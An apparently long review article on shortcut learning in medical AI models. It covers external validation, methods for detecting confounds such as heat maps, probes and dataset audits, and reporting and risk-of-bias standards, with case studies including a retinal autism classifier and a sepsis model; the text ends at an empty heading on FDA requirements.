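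Reviews of particular diseases also suggest modest differences. In *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022), the combined AUROC was 0.93 for internal tests and 0.90 for external ones. For the eye disease macular degeneration, *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 94% in studies with external validation, compared with 90% and 91% in studies without it. These comparisons are mostly between different models, so they could miss a drop if the developers with the best models were also the most likely to test them elsewhere. Researchers have to test the same model in both places to measure the drop.

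Researchers in some fields have hardly begun testing their models on outside data. *Alzheimer's disease digital biomarkers multidimensional landscape and AI model scoping review* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covered 86 models that used data such as speech, eye movements and motor activity. The average AUROC was 0.887 for the 21 models aimed at Alzheimer's disease and 0.821 for the 45 aimed at mild cognitive impairment. Only two studies included external validation. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026) reviewed 278 studies, including many that used brain scans, and found that about 8% used more than one dataset.

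External validation is more common in breast imaging. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) found it in eight of 13 studies of a three-dimensional form of mammography. Twelve of the 13 were retrospective, meaning that the researchers used existing scans.

In *SpeechDx*, Bhalla, Kieu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on one speech collection and tested them on another. They did this with 12 pretrained audio networks and reported the best result for each pair of collections. Within the group of respiratory and voice disorders, the best AUROCs were only 0.57 to 0.69. But a classifier trained to detect dementia reached an AUROC of 0.94 on a collection of people with aphasia, a language disorder usually caused by a stroke.

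That result is impressive as a test on new data, but it also means the classifier did not detect anything specific to dementia. It may have recognized disrupted language in general, or a recording difference common to both collections. Choosing the best of 12 networks after seeing the results also makes the scores somewhat too high. To support a claim about a particular disease, researchers need a second collection that includes people with similar conditions as well as healthy people.

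### Estimating the drop in advance

Outside data can be hard to get, so Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed estimating the external score without it. They shuffle the contents of each example, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the letters and words of a medical note, and train a new model on the shuffled examples. Shuffling destroys anatomy and meaning but preserves the overall mixture of dark and bright pixels, which can reveal the scanner. The researchers treat whatever the shuffled model achieves above 0.5 as the contribution of shortcuts, and subtract it:

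estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

The formula was tested on 13 datasets with 207,487 patients. The table shows some of the results. Small differences from the formula are due to rounding.

| Data and target | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated external | Actual external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, several conditions | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
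| CT scans, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds, normal or abnormal | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge notes, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Heart tracings, two conditions | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, internal scores were 0.20 higher than external scores, while the estimates were 0.04 lower. The estimate was closer to the external score than the internal score was in eight of 11 comparisons. The internal score was at least as close in the other three, which all involved large X-ray collections where scores actually dropped little.

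The estimate for the heart tracings was 0.18 too low, probably because shuffling leaves real signs of disease in this kind of data. One of the two conditions was hypertrophy, or thickened heart muscle, which often produces larger voltages, and shuffling changes the order of the voltages but not their size. Ong Ly and colleagues also tested their shuffled models on shuffled outside data. The heart model scored 0.60 and the others between 0.45 and 0.53, so at least some of what the heart model had learned also worked on a second collection.

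Subtraction is also a questionable way to separate shortcuts from signs of disease. In the two-hospital example, the scanner and the lung sign each give an AUROC of 0.80, and together they give about 0.90. If shuffling removed only the lung sign, the formula would predict 0.60 at a new hospital, but the lung sign would give 0.80 there.

The formula can also miss shortcuts. Shuffling scrambles chest tubes and left/right markers along with the anatomy, so a model that depended entirely on the tubes and markers could look free of shortcuts. A high shuffled score is a useful warning, but the formula can't replace an external test.

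### Other reasons for a lower score

A model without any shortcut can also score lower at another hospital, for example because the disease is less common there. Lower prevalence does not change the AUROC by itself, but it can greatly reduce the share of positive results that are correct. Zech and colleagues set a threshold for each test set that caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. With the network trained on both hospitals, 49% of positive results were correct at Mount Sinai and 1.3% in Indiana. Specificity was also lower in Indiana, but prevalence explains most of the difference. Even with Mount Sinai's specificity, fewer than 2% of positive results in Indiana would have been correct.

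A model's sensitivity can depend on how severe the cases are. Suppose a model detects 90% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones. The same model would have a sensitivity of 82% at a hospital where 80% of cases are severe and 58% at a clinic where 20% are severe. The patients in Zech and colleagues' data differed in a similar way. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients.

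The labels differed as well. At Mount Sinai, software read the radiologists' reports and marked an X-ray positive if they mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility. In Indiana, people read the reports and applied a stricter standard. A model can score lower at a new hospital simply because the hospital defines the disease differently. Conversely, a model trained on messy labels may score higher on an outside collection of clear cases that a doctor has chosen.

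A model's performance can also change within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) evaluated a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The AUROC was 0.76 on X-rays collected between February 2020 and February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set that extended to January 2022. Changes in the virus, vaccination, patients or equipment could have contributed.

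Researchers can check some of these explanations by comparing patients of similar severity at both hospitals, or by having the same doctors relabel both sets of images. If the gap remains, a shortcut becomes a more likely explanation.

### A heart model and a voice model

Some recent claims have held up better than the early COVID-19 work. *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI* (Poterucha, Jing and colleagues, 2025) describes EchoNext, a model trained on more than a million electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. It was trained to detect disease of the heart's valves, walls or chambers, which doctors normally confirm with an ultrasound scan. Its AUROC was about 0.85 on held-out patients and about 0.8 at three outside medical centers. It also performed similarly across care settings and racial and ethnic groups.

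These checks make it unlikely that most of the score came from one hospital's machines or from recognizing which department had recorded the ECG. They are less useful for detecting reliance on age, because heart disease becomes more common with age everywhere and the ECG changes with age too. A model that relied on age would therefore pass an external test. Comparing the model with age and sex alone, or testing it among people of the same age, would show how much it adds.

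Poterucha and colleagues also ran EchoNext on ECGs from nearly 85,000 patients who had never had a heart ultrasound, without telling their doctors the results. It rated about 9% of them as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of the high-risk group had an ultrasound for other reasons, and nearly three-quarters of those scans found structural heart disease. The rate of disease among everyone the model flagged was probably lower, because doctors tend to order scans for people they already suspect are ill. Still, the model flagged many people with undiagnosed disease, which is much stronger evidence that it works than a high score on an old dataset.

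The evidence for a recent depression model is weaker, although the dataset is unusually large. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, 2026) describes the model, which was trained on recordings from more than 23,000 people across the United States and tested on 5,353 others. Participants talked about a neutral subject, such as a favorite holiday, and filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety. For depression, the final model had an AUROC of 0.788, with sensitivity and specificity both 71.1%. In a population where 10% of people are depressed, about 21% of its positive results would be correct.

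The design avoids two common problems. No speaker was in both the training and test sets, and everyone recorded themselves under the same instructions, so the researchers did not recruit patients in a clinic and healthy people somewhere else. But participants used their own phones, tablets and laptops. If people with less money have cheaper devices and are also more likely to be depressed, differences in how the devices record sound could still predict the diagnosis. The researchers do not report results on an outside dataset, for each type of device, or on silence alone.

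Abramenko and colleagues tested whether the model depended on what people said. They used software to clone the voices from 590 test recordings and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. The AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, and with a passage from *1984* it was 0.67. Wording cannot explain the remaining performance, because the clones all said the same words. Age and sex could explain some of it, because a cloned voice preserves them. The cloning software may also reproduce some of the sound of the original device or room.

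The drop also contradicts the paper's claim that the model works without linguistic content. The researchers had trained part of the audio model to imitate a text model that processed transcripts of the recordings. The audio model could therefore pick up information about the words without producing a transcript.

It is also unclear what the model's score measures. Participants' depression and anxiety questionnaire scores correlated at 0.85, but the model's scores for the two conditions correlated at 0.999, so the model in effect produces a single score for both. That score may reflect general distress, or a characteristic such as age that is related to both conditions. An external test of depression alone would not reveal this problem.

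### Performance in routine use

A tool can reach many hospitals before anyone outside the company that made it has tested it. The Epic Sepsis Model uses patient records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model would have raised alerts in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

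A later study at Michigan found a likely shortcut. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. The figure was 87% using predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% using only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using only those made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied largely on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, much as an X-ray model can rely on chest tubes.

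Tests of this kind don't let a model's predictions affect care. To find out whether a tool helps patients, researchers have to compare care with and without it. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 per 1,000 without it, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. A shortcut such as a scanner mark could hardly produce this result, because both groups attended the same screening program and doctors confirmed the cancers independently of the AI score.

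### Repeated testing at each hospital

Because a model's accuracy depends on local patients, equipment and labels, success at a few outside hospitals does not guarantee success at the next. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argued in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterward. The COVID-19 model that lost 0.09 in AUROC at a single institution supports continued testing, because an earlier test at another hospital would not have revealed the later decline.

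Local testing shows whether a model works at a hospital now, which is what matters most to that hospital. But it is a poor way to detect shortcuts, because the hospital's own data can contain them. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the computer system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a pneumonia model that used these image differences would score better on a local test.

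Many hospitals also have too few cases for a precise result. The Indiana X-rays included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the network trained on X-rays from the other two hospitals was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. A small hospital might need years to collect enough cases to detect a moderate decline in performance, and its patients or scanners could change again in the meantime.

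Once doctors use a model, its results can influence the diagnoses that the hospital uses to check it. If doctors order more tests for patients with high scores, the hospital will find more disease among those patients and may miss disease among the rest. The model will then appear more accurate than it is. Hospitals can reduce this problem by fully testing a random sample of patients regardless of their scores.

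Neither local nor external testing will reliably expose a shortcut that comes from standard medical practice, such as the use of chest tubes, or of portable scanners for sicker patients. Hospitals therefore need to break down their results by department, type of scanner and stage of care. Kamran and colleagues were able to find the sepsis model's problem in one hospital's records because they looked separately at the predictions made before doctors had acted.

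## Looking inside the model and the dataset

Zech and colleagues discovered the reversed emergency X-rays by looking through the images. Researchers also inspect models and data more systematically. They use heat maps to study what a model's score depends on, probes to find out what the model has detected, and dataset audits to find out what predicts the diagnosis.

### Where a model looks

A heat map colors the parts of an image that contributed most to a model's score. Some methods cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes, while others calculate each region's contribution from the network's internal numbers.

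Heat maps are good at exposing shortcuts that appear in a specific part of the image. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of band-aids in skin photographs. These appear mostly next to harmless lesions, so a model can learn that a band-aid means no cancer. If the heat map highlights the band-aid, it is easy to see that the model is relying on it.

Pahde and colleagues distinguish artifacts that have a location in the image from those that don't, such as a slight shift in color or brightness between scanners. A shift like this affects the whole image, including the part a doctor would examine, so the heat map may highlight the right organ even though the model is using only its tint.

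### Autism in photographs of the retina

In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) reported detecting autism from photographs of the back of the eye with an AUROC, sensitivity and specificity of 1.00, even among four-year-olds. They used 1,890 photographs from 958 children and adolescents, half of whom had autism. They matched the two groups on age and sex, and put all of each person's photographs in either the training set or the test set.

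The heat maps highlighted the optic disc. Kim and colleagues then blacked out the least important parts of each image, 5% at a time. The models still had an AUROC of 1.00 when only the 10% of the image containing the disc was left. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were detecting a real biological difference, because earlier studies had found a thinner layer of nerve fibers in the retinas of people with autism.

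The two groups of photographs came from different sources. The participants with autism joined through the hospital's child psychiatry department between April and October 2022. The control photographs came from the ophthalmology department's files and dated from December 2007 to February 2023. Most of the control images also had panels showing age, sex and examination date, so Kim and colleagues removed the panels by cropping the top and bottom tenth of the images. But the panels suggest that different software had produced the two sets of files, and any difference in color correction, sharpening or compression would have remained after cropping.

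A difference of this kind would affect the optic disc along with everything else. In the photoacoustic study by Bender and colleagues, a network could identify the device almost perfectly from only about 1% of an image. A camera can even change how large the disc appears. *A generalizability analysis framework for bias resilience* describes two public collections of retinal photographs, one from a camera that captures 45 degrees of the retina and one from a camera that captures 60. If researchers resize both sets to the same width, as Kim and colleagues did with their photographs, the same disc will look about a third wider in the 45-degree image (60/45 ≈ 1.33). A model could then separate the groups by disc size without detecting any difference between the children.

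The erasing experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because Kim and colleagues removed only the least important parts. It shows that the area around the disc is sufficient, but a patch from elsewhere might have been too. They could have hidden the disc and trained new models on the rest, as Sourget and colleagues did for glaucoma. An AUROC near 1.00 without the disc would be strong evidence against an explanation based on the disc's anatomy.

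The study's other results also fit a difference between the photographs. Kim and colleagues trained models to distinguish severe autism from milder autism, using only the participants with autism:

| Task | Photographs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Autism or no autism | 1,890 | 1.00 |
| Severity, as rated by a trained examiner | 305 | 0.74 |
| Severity, from a questionnaire that caregivers usually complete | 556 | 0.44 |

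Everyone in the last two rows had joined through the same department within seven months, so the difference in origin could no longer help the models. The scores fell sharply, and the last is no better than guessing. The drop suggests but doesn't prove that the higher scores relied on origin, because severity may be harder to detect and these models had fewer training images.

A perfect score is suspicious. Doctors diagnose autism from behavior, and they miss some cases. If 1% of the 479 controls had undiagnosed autism, a test that detected the biology of autism perfectly would flag about five of them, and the study would count these as errors. A model that classified the photographs by their source would make no such errors.

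Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using a single hospital may limit how well their results generalize, but say that it controlled for variation in photography settings. It did so only if both groups were photographed in the same way, and the main text does not name the cameras. If some of the controls were photographed in 2022, the date alone is unlikely to be the cue, because the models classified every control correctly. A difference between the departments' cameras or software is a more likely cue.

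They also showed that the models were much less certain about 962 photographs of eye diseases from a public collection, and took this as evidence that the models could recognize unfamiliar cases. But a model that had learned to recognize two sources of photographs could also be uncertain about photographs from a third.

None of this proves the models used a shortcut, and nobody appears to have published a test of them at another hospital. Some people already treat the result as settled. Smithsonian Magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an AI Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD* profiles Edward Kang, who won second place in a major US science competition in 2026 for a model that uses retinal images to tell disorders apart. Kang says telling people with autism from neurotypical people "is not very difficult", because studies have already come close to 100% accuracy. Researchers could test that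 claim by photographing both groups with the same camera, in the same room, over the same weeks.

Other retinal models do respond to the general appearance of a photograph. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) describes an experiment on RETFound, a large pretrained model, in which researchers evened out or suppressed the color, contrast and brightness of the background but left the blood vessels and optic disc intact. Accuracy fell substantially from 0.806. The researchers warn that the background can contain real signs of disease as well as traces of the camera, so the drop does not separate the effects of the two.

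### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Researchers often use heat maps without knowing which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues simulated this situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to rely on artifacts planted in the images, then checked whether several kinds of explanation would reveal this reliance to someone unaware of the artifact. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artifacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on an artifact when it did not.

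Pahde and colleagues try to make the search more systematic. Their software finds groups of images with unusual explanations, or unusual features inside the network, and shows them to a person who judges whether they make medical sense. If the person identifies a few images with rulers, the researchers find a direction *h* in the network's internal representation that separates them from images without rulers. Every other image gets a bias score, *h* · *a*, where *a* is the list of internal numbers the network calculates for that image. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels and repeat the process with a better estimate of *h*.

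Researchers used this approach on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and ECGs, and found both natural and planted shortcuts. The approach saves a lot of labeling, and nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. But a person still has to recognize the shortcut when the software presents it. That is easy with a ruler and much harder with a faint color shift, or with a feature like the optic disc that has a plausible medical explanation.

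### Information that a model does not use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal representation to predict something other than the diagnosis, such as which scanner was used. They freeze the original model, so the probe can use only what the representation already contains. If the probe can identify the scanner, the representation contains information about it.

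Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other medical images. The networks were highly accurate, although human experts cannot see race in these images. A diagnostic model could therefore use information about race, but it does not necessarily do so.

A small invented example shows the difference. Suppose a network summarizes each X-ray as two numbers, *f* for the amount of fluid around the lungs and *s* for the scanner (0 or 1). Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

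| Model | Disease score | Can a probe identify the scanner? | Effect of changing *s* from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3*f* + 0*s* | Yes, perfectly | None |
| B | 3*f* + 2*s* | Yes, perfectly | Score rises by 2 |

The probe gives the same result for both models, but only model B uses information about the scanner. Similarly, recognizing cancer types from pathology features may not depend much on the hospital signal, which would explain why Zhang could remove most of that signal with almost no loss in performance.

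*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on real models trained with data in which a shortcut would or would not help. For chest X-rays, the biased training set had 4,975 women with pleural effusion and 4,975 men without it, but only 25 men with effusion and 25 women without it. The balanced set had 2,500 images from each of these four groups. The paper made the same comparison for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans, although the groups there could not be balanced exactly. The table shows how well a probe could identify a patient's sex.

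| Images | Network | AUROC for sex, biased model | AUROC for sex, balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Brain scans | 3D ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

The biased X-ray models were much less accurate for the group they handled worst, but the probe results for ResNet50 hardly differed. Achara and colleagues conclude that decodability is not a reliable sign of shortcut use. The second row is a partial exception, since balancing the data lowered its AUROC by 0.12. Even there, someone with only the biased model could not have told whether 0.877 was alarming or normal.

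### Attempts to measure use

Two methods from December 2025 are meant to measure whether a model uses the information it contains. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* computes the cosine similarity between the weights in a model's last layer and the weights of a probe. The similarity is 0 when the two sets of weights are unrelated and 1 when they point in the same direction. In the invented example, the probe's weights for *f* and *s* are (0, 1). The similarity is 0 for model A, whose weights are (3, 0), and 2/√13, or about 0.55, for model B, whose weights are (3, 2).

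The researchers tried the method on models that identify which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. A probe could identify the scanner from the models' representations with an AUROC of 0.91, but its weights had little in common with those of the main task. The two sets of weights still had little in common when the researchers trained a model to recognize the scanner as well, which raised the probe's AUROC to nearly 1.00.

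The researchers then planted a shortcut by choosing images so that most examples of each body part came from one type of scanner. For example, 658 of the 958 abdomen images came from the same type. The measure responded to this shortcut, as the similarity between the two sets of weights rose, especially in the model trained on both tasks. On a balanced set, with 300 images for each combination of body part and scanner type, the similarity stayed within the range expected for unrelated tasks.

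Next, the researchers examined an existing model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its weights were only weakly similar to those for the scanner probe and moderately similar to those for cervical length, an established sign of risk. The researchers concluded that the model relies on clinically meaningful information and not on how the images were made. The evidence that it doesn't rely on how the images were made is mixed, because its weights were also moderately similar to those for pixel spacing, the distance in the body that each pixel represents. The model receives pixel spacing as an input and needs it to judge real lengths, so this similarity may be legitimate. But pixel spacing is also an acquisition setting, and the similarity cannot show whether the model uses it to measure the cervix or as a shortcut.

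A high similarity can also be meaningless. Birth weight had one of the strongest links to premature birth, but the researchers dismissed this result because the representation contained so little information about birth weight (its probe had an AUROC of only 0.61).

Low similarity is weaker evidence against shortcut learning than the paper suggests. The paper argues that when a model with low similarity fails on a new scanner, shortcut learning can be ruled out as the cause. But suppose a scanner raises feature *f* by 1 and feature *s* by 5. A probe may rely entirely on *s*, where the difference is clearer, while the disease model relies entirely on *f*. The two sets of weights then have a similarity of 0, yet everyone examined with that scanner gets a higher disease score. If that scanner was used for a larger share of ill patients than healthy ones in the training data, the higher score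 would also have helped the model predict the diagnosis.

When Achara and colleagues removed the direction that indicated sex from their biased models, classification performance did not change, even though the models' errors were consistent with heavy use of sex as a shortcut. The models may have encoded sex in other ways that remained available after the removal.

Their own method, OSCAR, compares heat maps from three models. The first is the disease model being tested, the second predicts the suspected shortcut attribute, here the patient's sex, and the third predicts the disease after training on balanced data. For each model, OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each image and takes each region's median rank across all images. It then calculates how closely the tested model's ranking agrees with the sex model's, after subtracting what the balanced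 model's ranking can explain. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

The agreement was 0.76 to 0.92 on chest X-rays and 0.89 on brain scans. As Achara and colleagues added more images that broke the link between sex and effusion, the agreement on X-rays fell toward 0 and accuracy improved for the worst-affected group. OSCAR therefore tracked the shortcut as they changed its strength, and it could show which regions were involved.

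OSCAR still has the main weakness of heat maps, because two models can use the same region for different reasons. It is more useful for locating a shortcut than for detecting one, because researchers must name the attribute and have enough balanced data to train a comparison model. With that much data, they could check accuracy separately for men and women with and without the disease, which already exposed the problem in these experiments.

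Editing the input, as DeGrave and colleagues did with markers on X-rays, gives more direct evidence that a model uses a particular cue. This works best when the cue is a distinct object, which is easier to move from one image to another than the difference between two scanners.

### Checking the data before training

Learning a cue helps a model only if the cue predicts the diagnosis in the training data. Researchers can often test whether it does by trying to predict the diagnosis from the metadata alone.

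Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, trained models to predict heart attacks in people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain. They used ECGs from 44,370 visits to eight Swedish hospitals, and their best models had an AUROC of about 0.85. To check whether the models could have relied on differences between ECG machines, they trained a separate model on machine details, including brand, software version, location and cart number. Its AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing.

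This is good evidence against a shortcut based on those machines, even if the ECG model can recognize every machine perfectly. The same test would have warned of shortcuts based on the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' pooled data and on the recruitment routes in the UK COVID-19 audio study.

Nyström and colleagues had first trained their models to predict age and sex from other ECGs. They also tested whether this extra training had helped only by teaching the models to estimate a patient's age and sex. When they supplied age and sex directly, one model still scored 0.850 with the extra training and 0.814 without it, so the training had also helped in some other way.

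They conclude that age and sex do not appear to be shortcuts, but their test shows where the improvement came from, not how much of the final score depends on age. Heart attacks occurred in 0.8% of test visits by people under 46 and 9.8% of those by people over 74, so age alone must predict them fairly well.

*Data AUDIT* (2023) gives each metadata attribute two scores. Utility measures how much information the attribute provides about the diagnosis, and detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high, because a model can't exploit an attribute that the image doesn't reveal.

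In the earlier two-hospital example, half the patients are ill, so the diagnosis has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Within either hospital, the split is 80% to 20%, which leaves 0.72 bits. Knowing the hospital therefore removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty, which is its utility. In the autism study, knowing a participant's department removes all the uncertainty, so its utility is 1 bit, the highest possible. An audit would have flagged the department before anyone trained a model, provided that the photographs revealed it.

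*Data AUDIT* tested the utility and detectability scores with hundreds of trained models and found that they reliably identified nearly invisible planted artifacts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) describes its successor, G-AUDIT, which also works on text and other kinds of data. G-AUDIT plots each attribute's utility against its detectability and ranks the attributes by risk.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT and tried it on a set of images and a set of health records. The riskiest attributes of the images were height, width and year of collection. An image's dimensions can indicate which clinic or camera produced it, though few people would think to check them. Resizing every image to the same dimensions might not help, because large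 and small images can differ in sharpness after they are shrunk.

The health-record task was to identify stigmatizing language used by doctors. In several versions of it, medical specialty carried a higher risk than the patient's sex or race. An audit limited to sex and race, which fairness studies usually examine, would have missed the risk from specialty.

A high rank is a reason to investigate an attribute, but it doesn't prove that the attribute is a shortcut. Age would rank high in most datasets on heart disease, and a model may be right to use signs of aging. The scores also describe the dataset, so researchers still need to test whether a particular model uses the attribute. An audit is also limited to recorded attributes, and no ordinary metadata field would have revealed the cropping error in Pritha and colleagues' liver scans.

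## What reporting standards and regulators ask for

Journals and regulators partly determine whether researchers record and publish the details an audit needs, such as the scanner, the recruitment route or the examination date. Reporting guidelines list what researchers should describe in a paper, but a paper can follow them perfectly and still describe a badly confounded study. Risk-of-bias tools help readers judge whether to trust the accuracy a paper reports. Regulators decide whether a company has enough evidence to sell a product.

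According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, AI developers often use "validation" to mean curating data or tuning a model. But the FDA uses it to mean confirming that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) prefer "evaluation" in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* because "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

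### What researchers should describe

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for studies of models that predict whether a person has a disease or will develop one. It has 27 main items, some with several parts. STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and more than 240 people helped to develop it (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). STARD-AI adds or modifies 18 items compared with a checklist from 2015. The table shows the items most relevant to shortcuts, with their numbers.

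| Subject | TRIPOD+AI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Sources of the training and test data, and how representative they are (5a) | Whether the data come from routine care, the study itself or an open repository (11) |
| Participants | Number and location of centers, and who was eligible (6a, 6b) | How, where and when researchers found people, and whether they took everyone, a random sample or whoever was convenient (8–10) |
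| Equipment and processing | How and when researchers measured each input, and how they processed the data (7, 9b) | Make and model of each device, and the acquisition settings (13, 14) |
| Data split | How researchers divided the data (12a) | Training, validation, test and external sets, with their sizes (15b) |
| External data | Differences in setting, eligibility, outcome and inputs between training and test data (16) | How an outside dataset differs from the others (29) |

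STARD-AI is the more useful of the two for acquisition shortcuts because it explicitly covers devices. For example, the main text of the autism study by Kim and colleagues does not describe the cameras, which are covered by STARD-AI item 13.

Both checklists omit the comparison that reveals a shortcut, which is between people with and without the disease. STARD-AI item 25 covers the technical characteristics of the training, validation and test sets. In the two-hospital example, a random split would put about half of each set on each make of scanner. Researchers could report this under item 25, and the sets would look well balanced, but readers wouldn't learn that 800 of the 1,000 ill patients were scanned on the same make.

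Under TRIPOD+AI item 20b, researchers report the number of people and the number of cases from each data source, which would reveal whether cases and controls came from different sources. This would work less well if the two groups were scanned on different scanners in one hospital, because most researchers would treat the hospital as a single source. Item 7 is similarly limited because it covers whether researchers processed data in the same way across sociodemographic groups, whereas in the Spanish Alzheimer's recordings the file formats differed between patients and healthy people.

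A team that downloads a public collection can satisfy STARD-AI item 11 by naming the repository, even if the repository's records don't identify the hospital or device the data came from. Collections can also contain copies of each other's images, as Roberts and colleagues found in their COVID-19 review. To find these overlaps, researchers have to trace each image to its origin.

### Judging the risk of bias

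*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging a prediction model and the study behind it. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions cover four areas: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), outcomes, and analysis. An assessor answers each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", then rates the risk of bias in each area and overall.

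Several questions address shortcuts more directly than the reporting checklists do. Question 1.3 is whether the choice of participants produced a representative dataset. Questions 2.1 and 2.2 are whether researchers measured and processed the predictors in a similar way for all participants, which would include ill and healthy people. Question 2.4 is whether the predictors would be available when doctors are meant to use the model. Question 4.5, in the part about testing, is whether there is evidence that the researchers avoided leakage.

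An assessor who knows that a hospital recorded its patients on one device and its healthy volunteers on another should answer "no" to question 2.1. That answer doesn't automatically make the whole area high-risk, because the final rating is a matter of judgment.

The tool also allows a low rating for a model that nobody has tested externally. The lack of an external test could normally make the analysis high-risk, but Moons and colleagues say an assessor may change the overall rating to low if the researchers used a large dataset and some form of internal validation, and the other three areas raise no concern. More data would not have helped in the two-hospital example, because the scanner model would have an AUROC of 0.8 with either 2,000 or two million patients. Question 2.1 is the safeguard, but an assessor might well answer "yes" to it if the paper said only that everyone had a chest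 X-ray.

A model can rely on a shortcut and still be rated at low risk of bias, because PROBAST+AI defines bias as a systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance in its target population. Suppose a pneumothorax model relies on chest tubes, and researchers test it on a representative sample of hospital patients, many of whom have tubes. Its AUROC may be accurate for those patients, even though the model can't diagnose an untreated patient. To find the problem, an assessor would have to define the target population as untreated patients or apply question 2.4 strictly.

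### Sensor and voice measures

For measurements from phones and wearables, many researchers use the V3 framework, which Goldsack and colleagues published in 2020. V3 stands for verification, analytical validation and clinical validation. Take a phone app that measures how long people pause when they speak, as a possible sign of dementia:

1. **Verification** tests the sensor. Engineers play known sounds to the microphone and check that the recorded signal is accurate, usually on a bench and without patients.
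2. **Analytical validation** tests the algorithm that turns the signal into a measurement. Researchers record people and compare the app's pause lengths with those that a trained listener has marked.
3. **Clinical validation** tests whether the measurement identifies or predicts the condition in the people who will use the app.

Each step can fail separately. If one phone's noise filter cuts off quiet speech, the app will measure longer pauses on that phone. Analytical validation on several phones should reveal the error before anyone compares patients with healthy people.

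Many of the models in earlier sections lack this middle step and convert a recording directly into a disease score, so they produce no pause length or walking speed to compare with a reference. Researchers can still check whether the score is repeatable, for example by recording the same people on two phones in the same session. If the scores depend on the phone, the model fails analytical validation. This check doesn't require a second hospital or new diagnoses, but it would miss a model's reliance on cues that stay the same in both recordings, such as the speaker's age.

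### What the FDA requires

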